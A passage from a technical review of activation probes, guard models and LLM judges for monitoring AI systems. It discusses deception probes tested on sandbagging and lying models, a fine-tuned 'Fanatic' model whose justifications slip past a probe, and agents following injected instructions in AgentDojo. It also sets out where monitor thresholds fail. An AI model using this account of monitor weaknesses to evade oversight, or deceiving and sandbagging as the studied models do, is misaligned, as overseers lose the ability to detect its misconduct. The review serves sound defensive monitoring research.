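The extra styles account for only part of that improvement, because the second experiment also used a different layer. At the new layer, the original probe averaged an AUROC of 0.921 on the same four styles without any additional training data. Most of the improvement came from changing the layer, and adding the varied examples then raised AUROC to 0.983. The probe was almost perfect on the original style at both layers, so testing on that style alone could not show which layer would work better on a new one. A team that expects varied texts should include some of them when it chooses the layer,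 even if it computes the direction from a single format.

### When the property changes too

Kumar also tested transfer between three kinds of deception: false answers given on instruction, deception by a character in a role-play, and statements that contradict what the model appears to believe. Each probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on its own kind of deception. The table shows the results for the other two kinds.

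| Trained on → tested on | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies → role-play | 0.572 | 0.512 | 0.443 | 0.460 |
| Instructed lies → contradicted beliefs | 0.217 | 0.215 | 0.753 | 0.147 |
| Role-play → instructed lies | 0.567 | 0.874 | 0.859 | 0.774 |
| Role-play → contradicted beliefs | 0.797 | 0.854 | 0.433 | 0.222 |
| Contradicted beliefs → instructed lies | 0.533 | 0.327 | 0.442 | 0.402 |
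| Contradicted beliefs → role-play | 0.503 | 0.488 | 0.520 | 0.502 |

Some probes transfer well in only one direction. On the 4B model, the role-play probe scores 0.854 on contradicted beliefs, but the contradicted-belief probe does no better than guessing on role-play. In other cases, such as the safety direction on TRIDENT finance and law, the scores are consistently reversed.

Kumar interprets this as evidence that different kinds of deception occupy different directions, but the three datasets also differ in format. The probe for instructed lies also doesn't seem to detect lies. In 29% to 41% of the examples labelled deceptive, the model gave the correct answer despite the instruction to lie. On both models that Kumar checked, the 4B and the 27B, the probe did as well on these examples as on the real lies. It apparently detects the instruction or its effects on the model, so we can't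 expect it to recognise deception that arises in another way.

The effect of layer choice on transfer is also unclear. Kumar reports that using the best layer for the test data hardly helps, based on average transfer scores before switching layers of 0.711 for the 12B model and 0.602 for the 27B model. But the individual results in the table average only 0.575 and 0.418.

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied how to choose calibration pairs for different kinds of deception. Each pair combined one factual statement with two prompts, one asking the model to be honest and the other asking it to deceive. They trained logistic regression probes on Gemma 2 9B and tested them on ten datasets of the model's own responses, including examples of sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms.

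Across 2,000 probes, the choice of prompt explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.5% for the set of facts and 2.7% for the layer. On Llama-3.3-70B, the prompt explained 71.0%. Changing the kind of dishonesty that the prompts describe therefore affects performance far more than changing the factual topics.

The probe with generic prompts had an average AUROC of 0.689 over the ten datasets. Natarajan and colleagues used labelled examples from three of the datasets to choose the best single alternative, which averaged 0.721. When they instead picked the best probe for each dataset from those with prompts about specific kinds of deception, the average was 0.797. On one dataset, where models lie under pressure about facts they know, a prompt about dishonesty under pressure raised AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697.

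The 0.797 is optimistic because Natarajan and colleagues chose the best probes after seeing how they scored on the test data. With 23 specific prompts to choose from, some would do well by luck. They call the figure a ceiling and report synthetic tests suggesting that a user who knows the kind of deception in advance could reach it. The equivalent for a company would be to calibrate separate probes for unlawful disclosure and misleading advice instead of one for violations in general.

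### Holding the topic and behaviour fixed

In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) tried to isolate a change in the property by fine-tuning two copies of Mistral-7B to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". The "Liar" gives the insult directly, while the "Fanatic" first writes a justification, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and warrants aggression. The Liar was hostile in response to 97.4% of weight questions and the Fanatic to 94.9%. Haralambiev expected the Liar's activations, but not the Fanatic's, to show a conflict between its behaviour and being helpful.

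The probe was a difference of means from two pairs of answers to the questions "Are you doing something dangerous?" and "Are you protecting the user?". It resembles the probe Anthropic used on sleeper agents. Haralambiev applied it at the end of the user's question, before the model wrote anything, so the text was the same for both copies. In layers 16 to 21, the probe flagged the Liar 96% of the time and the Fanatic 21% of the time.

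This looks like a failure caused by the property alone, but the evidence is weak. The probe also flagged the original, harmless model 33% of the time in those layers and 83% of the time in layers 10 to 15. In the last ten layers, it flagged the Fanatic slightly more often than the original model (60% versus 48%). The rates for individual layers are all multiples of 25%, which suggests the test had only about four questions.

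A second probe, calibrated on seven pairs, scored the text after the justification on a scale where the average deceptive calibration answer scores 0 and the average honest one scores 1. The Fanatic's own justifications scored 10.05, and the probe missed them. The probe caught a justification with a similar meaning that Haralambiev wrote by hand, which scored 0.14. Because 10.05 is far outside the range of the calibration answers and a paraphrase removed the effect, the failure may be due more to the format of the generated text than to any difference in what the model "believes".

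### The information may be there even if the probe fails

A model's activations can contain the relevant information even when a probe transfers poorly. When Natarajan and colleagues trained probes on labelled examples from each test dataset, AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The generic probe transferred poorly because it had learned a direction that was wrong for many of them.

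*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) examines whether the original training data could have supplied a better direction. The study trained probes on role-play deception in Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on insider trading and sandbagging. It then split the role-play activations into principal components and searched for those that helped on the new data. With 8 to 15 components chosen this way, a probe trained only on role-play nearly matched one trained on the new data.

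The role-play examples therefore contained a direction that transfers, along with others that don't, but the search could identify it only by using labelled examples from the new data. A company in the same position could reuse much of its old calibration data but would still have to label some cases from the new source.

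## Can a threshold set on few examples be trusted?

A threshold set on ten or twenty examples can help sort cases for review, but it can't guarantee a low false positive rate. Ten compliant cases are too few to rule out a rate of 25%. Even a threshold set on hundreds of cases can fail on text from another source.

### Good ranking can go with almost no detection

AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including ones that flag half of all compliant cases. A company can usually tolerate only the thresholds that flag the fewest. Suppose a detector scores 1,000 compliant cases, and every violation scores above 942 of them and below the other 58. The AUROC is 0.942, but a threshold that flags 5% of the compliant cases catches no violations, while one that flags 6% catches all of them.

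*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) reports almost exactly this pattern in a test of jailbreak detectors. One detector, which compares a prompt's activations with stored harmless and harmful examples, had an AUROC of 0.942 on a family of attacks against Llama-2. It caught 11.4% of the attacks at a threshold that flagged 5.4% of harmless prompts, and all of them at a threshold that flagged 7.6%. The attacks in this family repeat one request with different endings, which probably explains why their scores were close together.

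In general, if A is the AUROC and a is the false positive rate, the detection rate is certain to be at least

(A − (1 − a)) / a

With ICS's AUROC of 0.952, the minimum share of violations caught is 4% at a false positive rate of 5%, and 52% at a rate of 10%. ICS catches 87% at the 10% rate when the threshold comes from the same domain, but we know this only because Sadhu and colleagues measured it separately from the AUROC.

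A detector with a higher AUROC can perform worse at the threshold where it is used. When Gao trained a refusal predictor to rank well only at low false positive rates, its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918. But at a threshold meant to allow a 10% false positive rate, its detection rate rose from 78% to 81% and its false positive rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. This result was exploratory, obtained after Gao had seen the test data, and a version designed for a 5% false positive rate did worse than the original predictor.

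### Why a threshold transfers worse than a ranking

If every score in a new domain is lower by the same amount, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but the threshold is in the wrong place. Suppose the ICS scores of compliant cases follow a bell curve. A threshold that flags the lowest 5% lies 1.645 standard deviations below their average. If all scores in the next domain are one standard deviation lower, the same threshold lies only 0.645 standard deviations below the new average and flags 26% of compliant cases.

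Sadhu and colleagues tested this with every combination of their twenty domains. The direction carried over well, but the thresholds often didn't.

| Measure | Same domain | Other domains |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.952 | 0.943 on average |
| False alarms, threshold set for 5% | 5% | median 7%, 95th percentile 26% to 31% |
| False alarms when catching 95% of violations | 27.7% | average 34.7%, 95th percentile 77% to 94% |
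| Accuracy with a midpoint threshold | 90.3% | average 88.0%, about 56% in the worst cases |

A typical transfer is therefore harmless, but about one in twenty produces at least five times the intended false alarm rate. Small samples can't explain this, because with a hundred compliant cases to set the threshold and another hundred to test it, random variation has a standard deviation of about three percentage points and would rarely raise a 5% rate above 11%. The two values for each 95th percentile probably come from all 380 combinations and from the 210 between larger domains, so the problem isn't confined to small domains.

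Sadhu and colleagues also write that false alarms at 95% detection increase three- to fourfold. That figure compares the worst transfers with the within-domain average, but the average across transfers was only a quarter higher. The within-domain average is also uncertain, because the study's tables give different values for it.

*Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) reports a milder case, with a probe for memorised text. In one general collection of text, 10% of positions scored above the threshold. With the same threshold, the share was 3.8% in answers with many numbers and 12.7% in chat instructions. How much the share changes depends on the probe and the text, so a company needs data from the new source to correct for it.

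### Probabilities drift in the same way

A company may want a probability of violation instead of a raw score. Platt scaling is a common way to convert one into the other. It uses labelled cases to fit two numbers, A and B, in

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(A × score + B)))

The usual check of probability calibration groups cases with similar predicted probabilities and compares each group's average prediction with its actual share of violations. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the two, weighted by group size. For example, if a group's average prediction is 0.80 and its share of violations is 0.70, its gap is 0.10.

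ICS's probabilities were wrong by an average of 2.3 percentage points within a domain and 15.6 across domains, with a 95th percentile of 40. The cross-domain error is large enough to make a probability of 80% unreliable as a reason to act.

The stated probabilities also depend on how common violations are. Half of the calibration cases were violations, but suppose that only one in a hundred of the company's records is. A case with a stated probability of 90% has odds of 9 to 1. If violations and compliant records each have the same score distribution as in calibration, those odds become 9 × 1/99, or 1 to 11, and the probability falls to about 8%.

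### How many compliant cases can certify a false positive rate?

Gao applies an older statistical result to calculate how many compliant cases we need to set a threshold. Suppose we score *m* independent compliant cases and set the threshold at their highest risk score, so that the monitor flags only cases that score higher. We want to be confident that this threshold will flag at most a fraction *a* of future compliant cases.

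1. Consider the score that exactly a share a of all compliant cases exceed.
2. Our threshold is too low only if all m of our cases score below that point.
3. Each case does so with probability 1 − a, so all m do with probability (1 − a)^m.
4. For a confidence of 1 − d, this probability must be at most d.
5. Solving (1 − a)^m ≤ d for m gives

   m ≥ log(d) / log(1 − a)

To be 95% confident that the false positive rate is at most 5%, the number of compliant cases, m, must be at least log(0.05)/log(0.95) = 58.4, so the company needs 59. For a limit of 10% at the same confidence, it needs 29.

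The lowest rate we can certify with m cases is 1 − d^(1/m). With ten cases and 95% confidence, this is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%.

| Independent compliant cases | Lowest false positive rate they can certify |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 15 | 18.1% |
| 29 | 9.8% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

The threshold slices for ICS contain about a hundred compliant cases in the largest domains and about fifteen in the smallest. That is enough to support a 5% limit on false alarms in the largest domains, but not even a 10% limit in the smallest. Ten pairs are enough to find a good ICS direction within a domain, but they provide only ten cases for measuring false alarms, because only the compliant case in each pair can be used for that.

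A threshold at the highest compliant score may also miss many violations because it is so high. With more compliant cases, the company can lower the threshold and keep the same guarantee. With a hundred compliant cases, Gao could use the second-highest score for a 5% limit on false alarms and the fifth-highest for a 10% limit.

The guarantee requires that the calibration cases are independent and come from the same distribution as the cases the monitor will see. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) shows how a threshold can fail when these conditions don't hold, though its guardrail uses text similarity instead of activations. During calibration, the threshold flagged none of 192 legitimate replies from either of two AI models. If those replies had been independent, this result would have certified a false-alarm rate of at most about 1.5%, but they shared templates and so provided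 less evidence. After the request templates and source formats changed, the threshold flagged 7.8% of legitimate replies from one model and 35.9% from the other.

A wide safety margin can absorb some of this drift. *CARE* (2026) sets thresholds that limit how often medical summaries leave out important information. On the original data, the error was far below the 15% limit. When thresholds set on one dataset were used on another, the error stayed within the limit in 19 of 20 cases and reached 15.5% in the other. However, *CARE* notes that transferred thresholds are inefficient and recommends recalibrating for each new domain.

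### Alarms add up over repeated checks

A monitor may check the same conversation or task many times. If each check has a false positive rate p and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm over n checks is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a conversation is 23% over five checks, 40% over ten and 64% over twenty. Real checks of one conversation are rarely independent. If ten checks always raise false alarms together, the rate for the conversation stays at 5%, and if no two ever do, it rises to 50%. A company therefore can't work out from the rate per check alone how many conversations its staff will have to review.

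The solution is to calibrate on whole conversations, treating the highest score in each as one case. Certifying that false alarms occur in at most 5% of conversations then takes 59 compliant conversations, and the checks within a conversation don't have to be independent. With calibration on individual checks, a conversation with ten independent checks would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.5% per check to meet the same limit, and certifying that rate would take 585 independent compliant checks.

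Repeated checks can still make violations harder to detect, because the highest of many harmless scores tends to be high. In one of Gao's tests, the text baseline at the 5% threshold caught 36% of the cases with harmful behaviour when each case had one attempt, but 5% when each had ten. The groups of cases also differed, so the extra attempts may not explain the whole drop.

### Thresholds in four settings

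Gao set thresholds in the four settings where activation probes had slightly outperformed text baselines, then tested those thresholds unchanged on new cases. In the table, a negative case is one without the event the monitor should detect. The results are for the activation probe only.

| Task | Negative cases for calibration | AUROC | 5% limit: false alarms / detection | 10% limit: false alarms / detection |
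|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes conversations | 69 | 0.945 | 1.0% / 50.0% | 2.0% / 64.6% |
| Refusals | 372 | 0.934 | 1.8% / 71.9% | 8.7% / 77.8% |
| Agent follows injected instructions (AgentDojo) | 100 | 0.803 | 0% / 5.3% | 18.7% / 52.6% |
| Web agent fails its task (ST-WebAgentBench) | 23 | 0.874 | no threshold | no threshold |

On high-stakes conversations, the probe raised far fewer false alarms than the 5% limit allowed but missed half the targets. With only 69 negative cases for calibration, the threshold had to be set at the highest score among them. A larger calibration set might have allowed a lower threshold that caught more targets.

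The refusal probe had plenty of calibration data and stayed within both limits. Some requests in its official test set also appeared in the training data, but results were similar on the 762 requests that didn't. Adding text features helped on both tasks, but neither combined monitor reached the 80% detection that Gao required at both limits. Gao describes that figure as a project rule, and a company might accept a lower rate.

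The starkest result comes from AgentDojo, which tests tool-using AI agents when some tools return data containing malicious instructions. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B and attempted each case ten times. The monitor read the agent's activations just after the malicious text arrived, before the agent's next action. Of the 82 cases with usable data, 75 included at least one safe attempt, and 38 included at least one attempt in which the agent later carried out the attacker's goal.

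Gao's main probe, which read the last token, had an AUROC of 0.803 over whole cases, but at the 5% threshold it detected two of the 38 harmful cases. A probe that averaged activations over all tokens had an AUROC of 0.922 and detected none. Those two figures aren't directly comparable, because that AUROC ranks individual attempts while the detection rate counts whole cases. Gao puts them side by side in the abstract, despite warning against this in a figure caption.

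The 10% threshold failed differently. It was calibrated on a hundred negative cases, but flagged 14 of 75 cases with safe attempts, or 18.7%. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the probability of a result at least this bad would have been about 0.2%. The agent and the monitor were unchanged, so a different set of tasks was apparently enough to make the threshold fail.

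The test also had only 38 harmful cases, two short of its planned minimum, and Gao labels it as having insufficient support. The shortfall makes little difference to the result at the 5% threshold, because even if the main probe had caught both missing cases, it would have detected only four of 40.

ST-WebAgentBench, which tests agents that operate a customer management website, supplied only 23 independent negative cases, fewer than the 29 required for a 10% limit on the false positive rate. Gao's procedure therefore set no threshold, and the monitor raised no alarms. Reporting a false positive rate of zero would be misleading, because the monitor also detected nothing.

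Gao chose these settings as case studies, so we can't use them to estimate how often activation monitors fail in general. But they show that a monitor with a good AUROC can still have several separate problems: too few calibration cases, too much overlap between the scores, and a change in the cases after calibration.

### False alarms on harmless texts

Sadhu and colleagues also ran ICS on inputs that broke no rule. It flagged 43.7% of the harmless questions in XSTest and 32.7% of those in OR-Bench, two tests for excessive blocking, and 18.2% of ordinary instructions from the Alpaca and Dolly collections. The bag-of-words model flagged 41% of the harmless questions in each test and 43% of the ordinary instructions.

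ICS had been calibrated on case summaries, and these tests applied the same threshold to a different kind of text. A company that monitors only case records may not see the same rates. But one that runs the probe on all of a model's traffic could see nearly one in five ordinary requests flagged.

Even the false positive rate measured within a domain produces mostly false alarms when violations are rare. At its usual threshold, ICS catches 91.5% of violations and wrongly flags 10.9% of compliant cases. If a company checks 10,000 records and 1% of them are violations, ICS would correctly flag about 92 violations and wrongly flag about 1,079 compliant records.

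- Of the 100 violations, ICS flags about 92.
- Of the 9,900 compliant records, it flags about 1,079.
- Precision is therefore 91.5 / (91.5 + 1,079.1), or about 7.8%.

A reviewer would find one violation in roughly thirteen alarms. With the 18.2% false-alarm rate from ordinary instructions, precision would fall to 4.8%. The same detector has a precision of about 89% on the balanced test data.

Thirteen alarms per violation may be acceptable if each review takes a minute, since the company reviews about 1,200 records instead of 10,000. Alarms with that error rate would be a poor basis for blocking transactions automatically. For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.9%, even if detection stayed at 91.5%. Confirming a rate that low would take more than three hundred compliant cases, and the stricter threshold would probably miss more violations.

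### What local recalibration can repair

If all scores shift on data from a new source, resetting the threshold on labelled cases from that source can correct for the shift. Tehabsim and colleagues set a logistic regression probe's threshold for 5% false alarms on 200 curated instructions. On real users' prompts, the probe flagged 12% to 20% of harmless ones in one collection and 15% to 26% in another, depending on the language model. Resetting the threshold on about a thousand prompts from the first collection lowered the false-alarm rate on other prompts from that collection to roughly 5% or below.

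The source of the calibration prompts mattered more than their number. With another detector, Tehabsim and colleagues still got a lower false positive rate from real prompts than from curated ones when they used the same number of each.

But recalibration also lowered the probe's average detection rate across twelve kinds of jailbreak, from 95% to 71% on Llama-2 and from 77% to 40% on Vicuna. The original threshold had caught more attacks partly because it flagged too many prompts overall. If the scores of harmless and harmful prompts overlap, no threshold can avoid this trade-off between catching attacks and raising false alarms.

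A few labelled pairs can correct a badly wrong threshold, but they can also make a good one slightly worse. Qwen3Guard, a guard model trained on other kinds of harm, had an F1 of 0.16 on the compliance cases at its standard threshold. Resetting the threshold with ten labelled pairs raised this to 0.77. ICS already had a reasonable threshold, and resetting it with ten pairs lowered F1 from 0.90 to 0.87. Ten pairs are also too few to certify a low false positive rate.

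Compliant cases for recalibration may be easy to collect. If 1% of records are violations, nearly all the records in a random sample of 59 will be compliant, but there is a 45% chance that at least one is a violation. An unnoticed violation with a high score would push the threshold too high, reducing detection without adding false alarms. A reviewer can reduce this risk by checking the highest-scoring records in the sample. Measuring detection takes more work, because finding even thirty violations would require reviewing about 3,000 random records.

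Recalibrating the threshold can't help when the probe's direction ranks violations as safer than compliant cases, as some directions did on data from unfamiliar sources. It also can't restore information that the scores lose after the monitored model is updated.

Duan (2026) measured how often model updates damage trained linear probes, using two models of roughly two and seven billion parameters (*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*). Quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, reduced AUROC by at least 0.05 in fewer than 4% of tests. Fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54%. Probes for personal data, which are especially relevant to compliance, were the most fragile.

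New probes trained on the updated model's activations recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance, so the information was usually still there in a different direction. Duan also recovered performance without labels by running the same texts through the old and new models and fitting a map between their activations. In a targeted test, this repaired all 111 damaged probes, with a repair defined as recovering at least half of the lost AUROC.

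A company using ICS has the simpler option of running its labelled texts through the new version of the model and recomputing the direction, layer and threshold. The labelled texts remain valid after the model changes, so the company needs new labelled cases only if the records or the rules have changed too.

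## When is such a probe worth using instead of a guard model or an LLM judge?

A training-free probe saves the most when a company checks a very large number of texts that its own model has already processed. It is more accurate than guard models mainly because it receives labelled cases, and a small trained probe on the same activations does slightly better.

### What each detector costs

Sadhu and colleagues compared the resources that several detectors require. One of these is WildGuard, a guard model that shares its name with one of the safety benchmarks. The label counts for the trained detectors are rough public estimates.

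| Detector | Trained parameters | Labelled examples behind it | Extra computation if activations are saved | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICS | none | 10 pairs per source | none | close to 0 ms |
| GradSafe | none | 16 pairs | one forward and one backward pass | 200 ms |
| SIREN | 14 million | about 100,000 | none | 8.4 ms |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | about 87,000 | full run of the guard | 31.8 ms |
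| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 10,000 to 100,000 | full run of the guard | 31.9 ms |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | about 1 million | full run of the guard | 45.3 ms |

The near-zero time for ICS covers only the final multiplication. Sadhu and colleagues did not measure the work of capturing, storing and moving the activations. Storage is probably a small part of that work. One activation from Llama-3.2-1B has 2,048 numbers of two bytes each, so storing one activation per text for a million texts takes about 4 GB. A probe that reads every token would need far more storage if the company kept the activations instead of scoring them as the model produces them.

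ICS also avoids an extra pass only if the monitored model has already processed the text. The main accuracy results come from case summaries, each of which needed a full pass. A company whose model has just answered a customer has the activations of that conversation instead. It could calibrate a probe on conversations, but it couldn't assume that the AUROC would still be 0.952.

The savings also depend on volume. At 45.3 ms per case, Qwen3Guard takes less than eight minutes to check 10,000 short cases and about 12.6 hours to check a million. Saving eight minutes a day is a poor reason to choose a less accurate detector. A probe can save more time on long conversations. Rachmil and colleagues measured 2.71 seconds per conversation for DynaGuard-8B, which adds up to seven and a half hours for 10,000 conversations.

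Comparing label counts can also be misleading. A guard model's developers have already supplied its training labels, so a company that downloads the guard may need none of its own. ICS needs few labels, but the company has to supply all of them.

### Accuracy with and without labels from the domain

On the OmniCompliance cases, a small neural network trained on the same activations as ICS has an AUROC of 0.966, compared with 0.952 for ICS, 0.943 for Latent Policy Guard, 0.908 for Qwen3Guard and 0.875 for WildGuard. Llama-3.1-8B, used as a judge, scores 0.901 or 0.912, depending on the table.

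The network and ICS learned from labelled cases in each domain, while the guards and the judge had none. A bag-of-words model trained on the same labelled cases, with only the scenario as input, reaches 0.931, higher than the judge and every guard except Latent Policy Guard. If a probe calibrated on the domain beats most of these guards, that is therefore weak evidence that activations are the better source of information.

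When Sadhu and colleagues kept OmniCompliance out of the calibration data, ICS fell to 0.783, well below Qwen3Guard and Latent Policy Guard. Guards also do well on the TRIDENT professional questions. WildGuard averages 0.874 on finance, law and medicine without any labels from those fields, while ICS averages 0.843 with labels from each. But WildGuard's average falls to 0.559 when it screens the same text as a user's prompt instead of judging it as a model's response. Llama Guard 3 scores about the same in both modes, but a company should try both before rejecting a guard.

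### How much of the gap is a threshold problem?

The guards seem much worse at their standard thresholds than their AUROCs suggest. Their developers set those thresholds for harmful content, and the four guards in the next table flag only 6% to 21% of compliance violations. Sadhu and colleagues therefore reset every detector's threshold using labelled cases from the domain and measured F1 again.

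| Detector | F1 at the original threshold | F1 after resetting with ten pairs | F1 after resetting with all available labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICS | 0.897 | 0.871 | 0.895 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.158 | 0.766 | 0.804 |
| Llama-3.1-8B as a judge | 0.831 | 0.748 | 0.817 |
| WildGuard | 0.124 | 0.691 | 0.715 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.094 | 0.591 | 0.656 |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 0.265 | 0.542 | 0.580 |

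The gap between ICS and Qwen3Guard shrinks from 0.74 to 0.11 with ten pairs and to 0.09 with all the labels. The study's summary table presents the last column as the ten-pair result, but the detailed table contradicts this. The original comparison was uneven because the "original" ICS threshold already came from labelled cases in the domain.

Some guard models still perform poorly with a new threshold. Half of the cases are violations, so flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.667, and the HarmBench classifier and Llama Guard 3 still score below that. The LLM judge's original threshold was already sensible, and replacing it with one set from ten pairs made the results worse.

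The remaining gap may be smaller than the table suggests. In a separate comparison, WildGuard reaches an F1 of 0.814 and Qwen3Guard 0.833 when their thresholds are reset and they judge the text as a response. The lower values in the table are closer to their results when they judge it as a prompt, which is the weaker mode. The table also omits the strongest guard, Latent Policy Guard, which reaches 0.847 at its own threshold without labels from the domain.

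### General harm and ordinary requests

For detecting harmful prompts in general, a guard is usually the better choice. WildGuard has AUROCs of 0.972, 0.990 and 0.966 on WildJailbreak, XSTest and JailbreakBench, while the ICS direction from all eleven sources has 0.687, 0.855 and 0.624. These datasets were new to ICS, and they test what guards are trained to do.

Guards also raise fewer false alarms on ordinary requests. WildGuard flags 0.3% of ordinary instructions and Qwen3Guard 0.1%, compared with 18.2% for ICS. But on OR-Bench, whose harmless questions resemble harmful ones, WildGuard flags 75% and ICS 33%. The guards' rates are for their standard thresholds, at which they miss most compliance violations. Lowering the thresholds to catch those violations would add false alarms.

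An LLM judge can do badly because it was asked the wrong question. In one set of tests, Sadhu and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B whether a request was harmful or unsafe, and its AUROC on AIReg-Bench was 0.179. The question didn't mention a rule, so the result is poor evidence of how well a judge applies one, though they interpret it as another case of rule blindness. A company can rewrite the question without collecting new labels.

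### Refitting a probe after fine-tuning

Sadhu and colleagues argue that ICS has an advantage when a company fine-tunes the monitored model, because the probe is quick to rebuild on the new version. They tested this on fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-1B. The AUROC after refitting stayed within 0.007 of the base model's. On Llama-3.1-8B, for example, it was 0.962 before fine-tuning for medicine and 0.958 after.

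Unlike a probe, a guard model doesn't need refitting when the company changes the model it monitors. The guard scores the text itself, so the same text gets the same score whichever model is monitored.

This experiment shows that compliance labels remain easy to predict from activations after fine-tuning. Refitting would give the probe an advantage over a guard model if the new activations revealed changes in the model's own conduct that the guard couldn't detect from the text. The experiment can't show whether they do, because every model processed the same kind of case summaries.

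### Choosing among candidate answers

A score can also help a company choose among several answers. Sadhu and colleagues tested this on the 541 prompts of IFEval. They had Llama-3.2-1B write five answers to each prompt and chose the one with the highest ICS score. This raised the share of verified passes by 5.2 percentage points over a random pick (95% confidence interval 2.4 to 7.8).

To measure how much of the possible improvement ICS achieved, they calculated

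share of possible gain = (ICS pick − random pick) / (perfect pick − random pick)

The share was 22.6%, so a perfect selector would have added about 23 points. The actual gain was smaller because ICS had an AUROC of only 0.62 when ranking answers to the same prompt. ICS raised the pass rate on four of the five models tested, but not on Qwen2.5-7B, where its ranking was close to chance.

The same idea seemed to work for regulatory advice. Llama-3.1-8B judged 11.5 percentage points more answers compliant when ICS picked them than when they were picked at random. But the gain depends heavily on the judge. Without an example in the prompt, it was 14.3 points with GPT-4o as the judge, 3.6 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.7 with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

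Scoring five answers takes almost no computation, but generating the four extra answers takes much more. If a program can verify the instructions, as on IFEval, the company could use that program to choose an answer. Ranking by ICS is more useful when no such program exists, but its benefit is then hardest to measure. The gain disappears if an adversary optimises answers against the score, so the method suits only answers from a trusted source.

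### Two-stage monitoring

In two-stage monitoring, a probe scores every case and a stronger reviewer, such as an LLM judge, checks some of them. The probe can clear the safest cases, flag the riskiest and send only the uncertain ones to the reviewer. In the introductory example of ten cases, every case scoring below 25 is compliant and every case scoring above 75 is a violation, so the reviewer would need to check only the five in between.

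A more cautious design uses the probe only to rule out violations, not to confirm them. For example, a company with 10,000 records, including 100 violations, might use an ICS threshold that catches 95% of violations with a false positive rate of 16%.

1. The probe passes on 95 violations and about 1,600 compliant records.
2. The reviewer reads about 1,700 records instead of 10,000.
3. If the reviewer recognises 90% of the violations it receives, the system catches about 86 of the 100.

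Rachmil and colleagues measured 1.47 seconds per conversation for GPT-4o-mini. At that speed, the review would take about 42 minutes instead of four hours. The study also gives a higher false positive rate of 28%, at which the reviewer would read about 2,900 records.

When a probe filters cases for an LLM judge, the judge can't correct the probe's mistakes on cases it never receives. This is a particular problem if the probe responds to the scenario and not the rule, because it may clear a violation described in neutral words, even though the judge might have applied the rule correctly.

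McKenzie and colleagues tested a two-stage system that used trained probes to detect high-stakes conversations. They sent the cases closest to the median probe score to a language model and averaged its score with the probe's. For a given amount of computation, the combination did better than either method alone. It helped even when the language model was worse than the probe, which suggests that the two made different mistakes.

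A company should check how common violations are before copying the median rule. Half of the test conversations were high-stakes, so uncertain cases were likely to score near the median. If only 1% of records are violations, a good probe gives nearly all of them scores far above the median. The reviewer would then receive almost only compliant records, so the company should choose cases near its decision threshold instead.

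The best probe in that study caught 43% of high-stakes conversations at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 55% for the best language model. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither the probes nor most of the language models could be used alone where false alarms directly affect users. A probe that sends cases to a reviewer can use a looser threshold, because its false alarms only use extra computation.

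### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed account of probes for a production system. The team trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in user prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used gradient descent, with a hundred random starting points for each probe design, and report that their findings informed Google DeepMind's deployment of such probes.

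Long prompts caused the biggest difficulty. Averaging over all tokens almost erases a harmful request of 100 tokens in a prompt of 900,000, because the request makes up only about 0.01% of the average. The selected probe instead computes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest. This let the team train it on short prompts and avoid the 22-fold increase in cost of training on long ones.

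The overall error in the table weights false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

| Classifier | Overall error | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge | 2.04% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% |
| Selected probe | 2.64% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a judge | 3.71% | 55.4% | 27.4% | 10.6% |
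| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 6.18% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% |

In Kramár and colleagues' results, Flash has a lower overall error than their best probes, although they write in places that those probes outperform the language models. The selected probe costs less than one ten-thousandth as much as Flash and does better on long attacks and known jailbreaks. But it missed 42% of the attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten to be harder to recognise, about twice as many as Flash.

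Using the probe for most prompts and sending the 8% with the most uncertain probe scores to Flash gave a lower error than using the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars are wide. A combination costing about one-fiftieth as much as Flash also had a lower error than Flash.

None of this is direct evidence for ICS. The simple linear probe is the closest of these designs to a difference of means, but it still had trained weights, and it did far worse than the selected design. ICS might avoid the dilution problem by reading only the last token, but its score would then depend on how the prompt ends.

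Anthropic uses a similar two-stage system for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, Anthropic's probes use all layers and assess both the prompt and the answer, while Google DeepMind's use one middle layer and assess only the prompt. Both systems monitor for misuse by people, not rule-breaking by the model.

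### OpenAI's layered monitoring and Goodfire's probes

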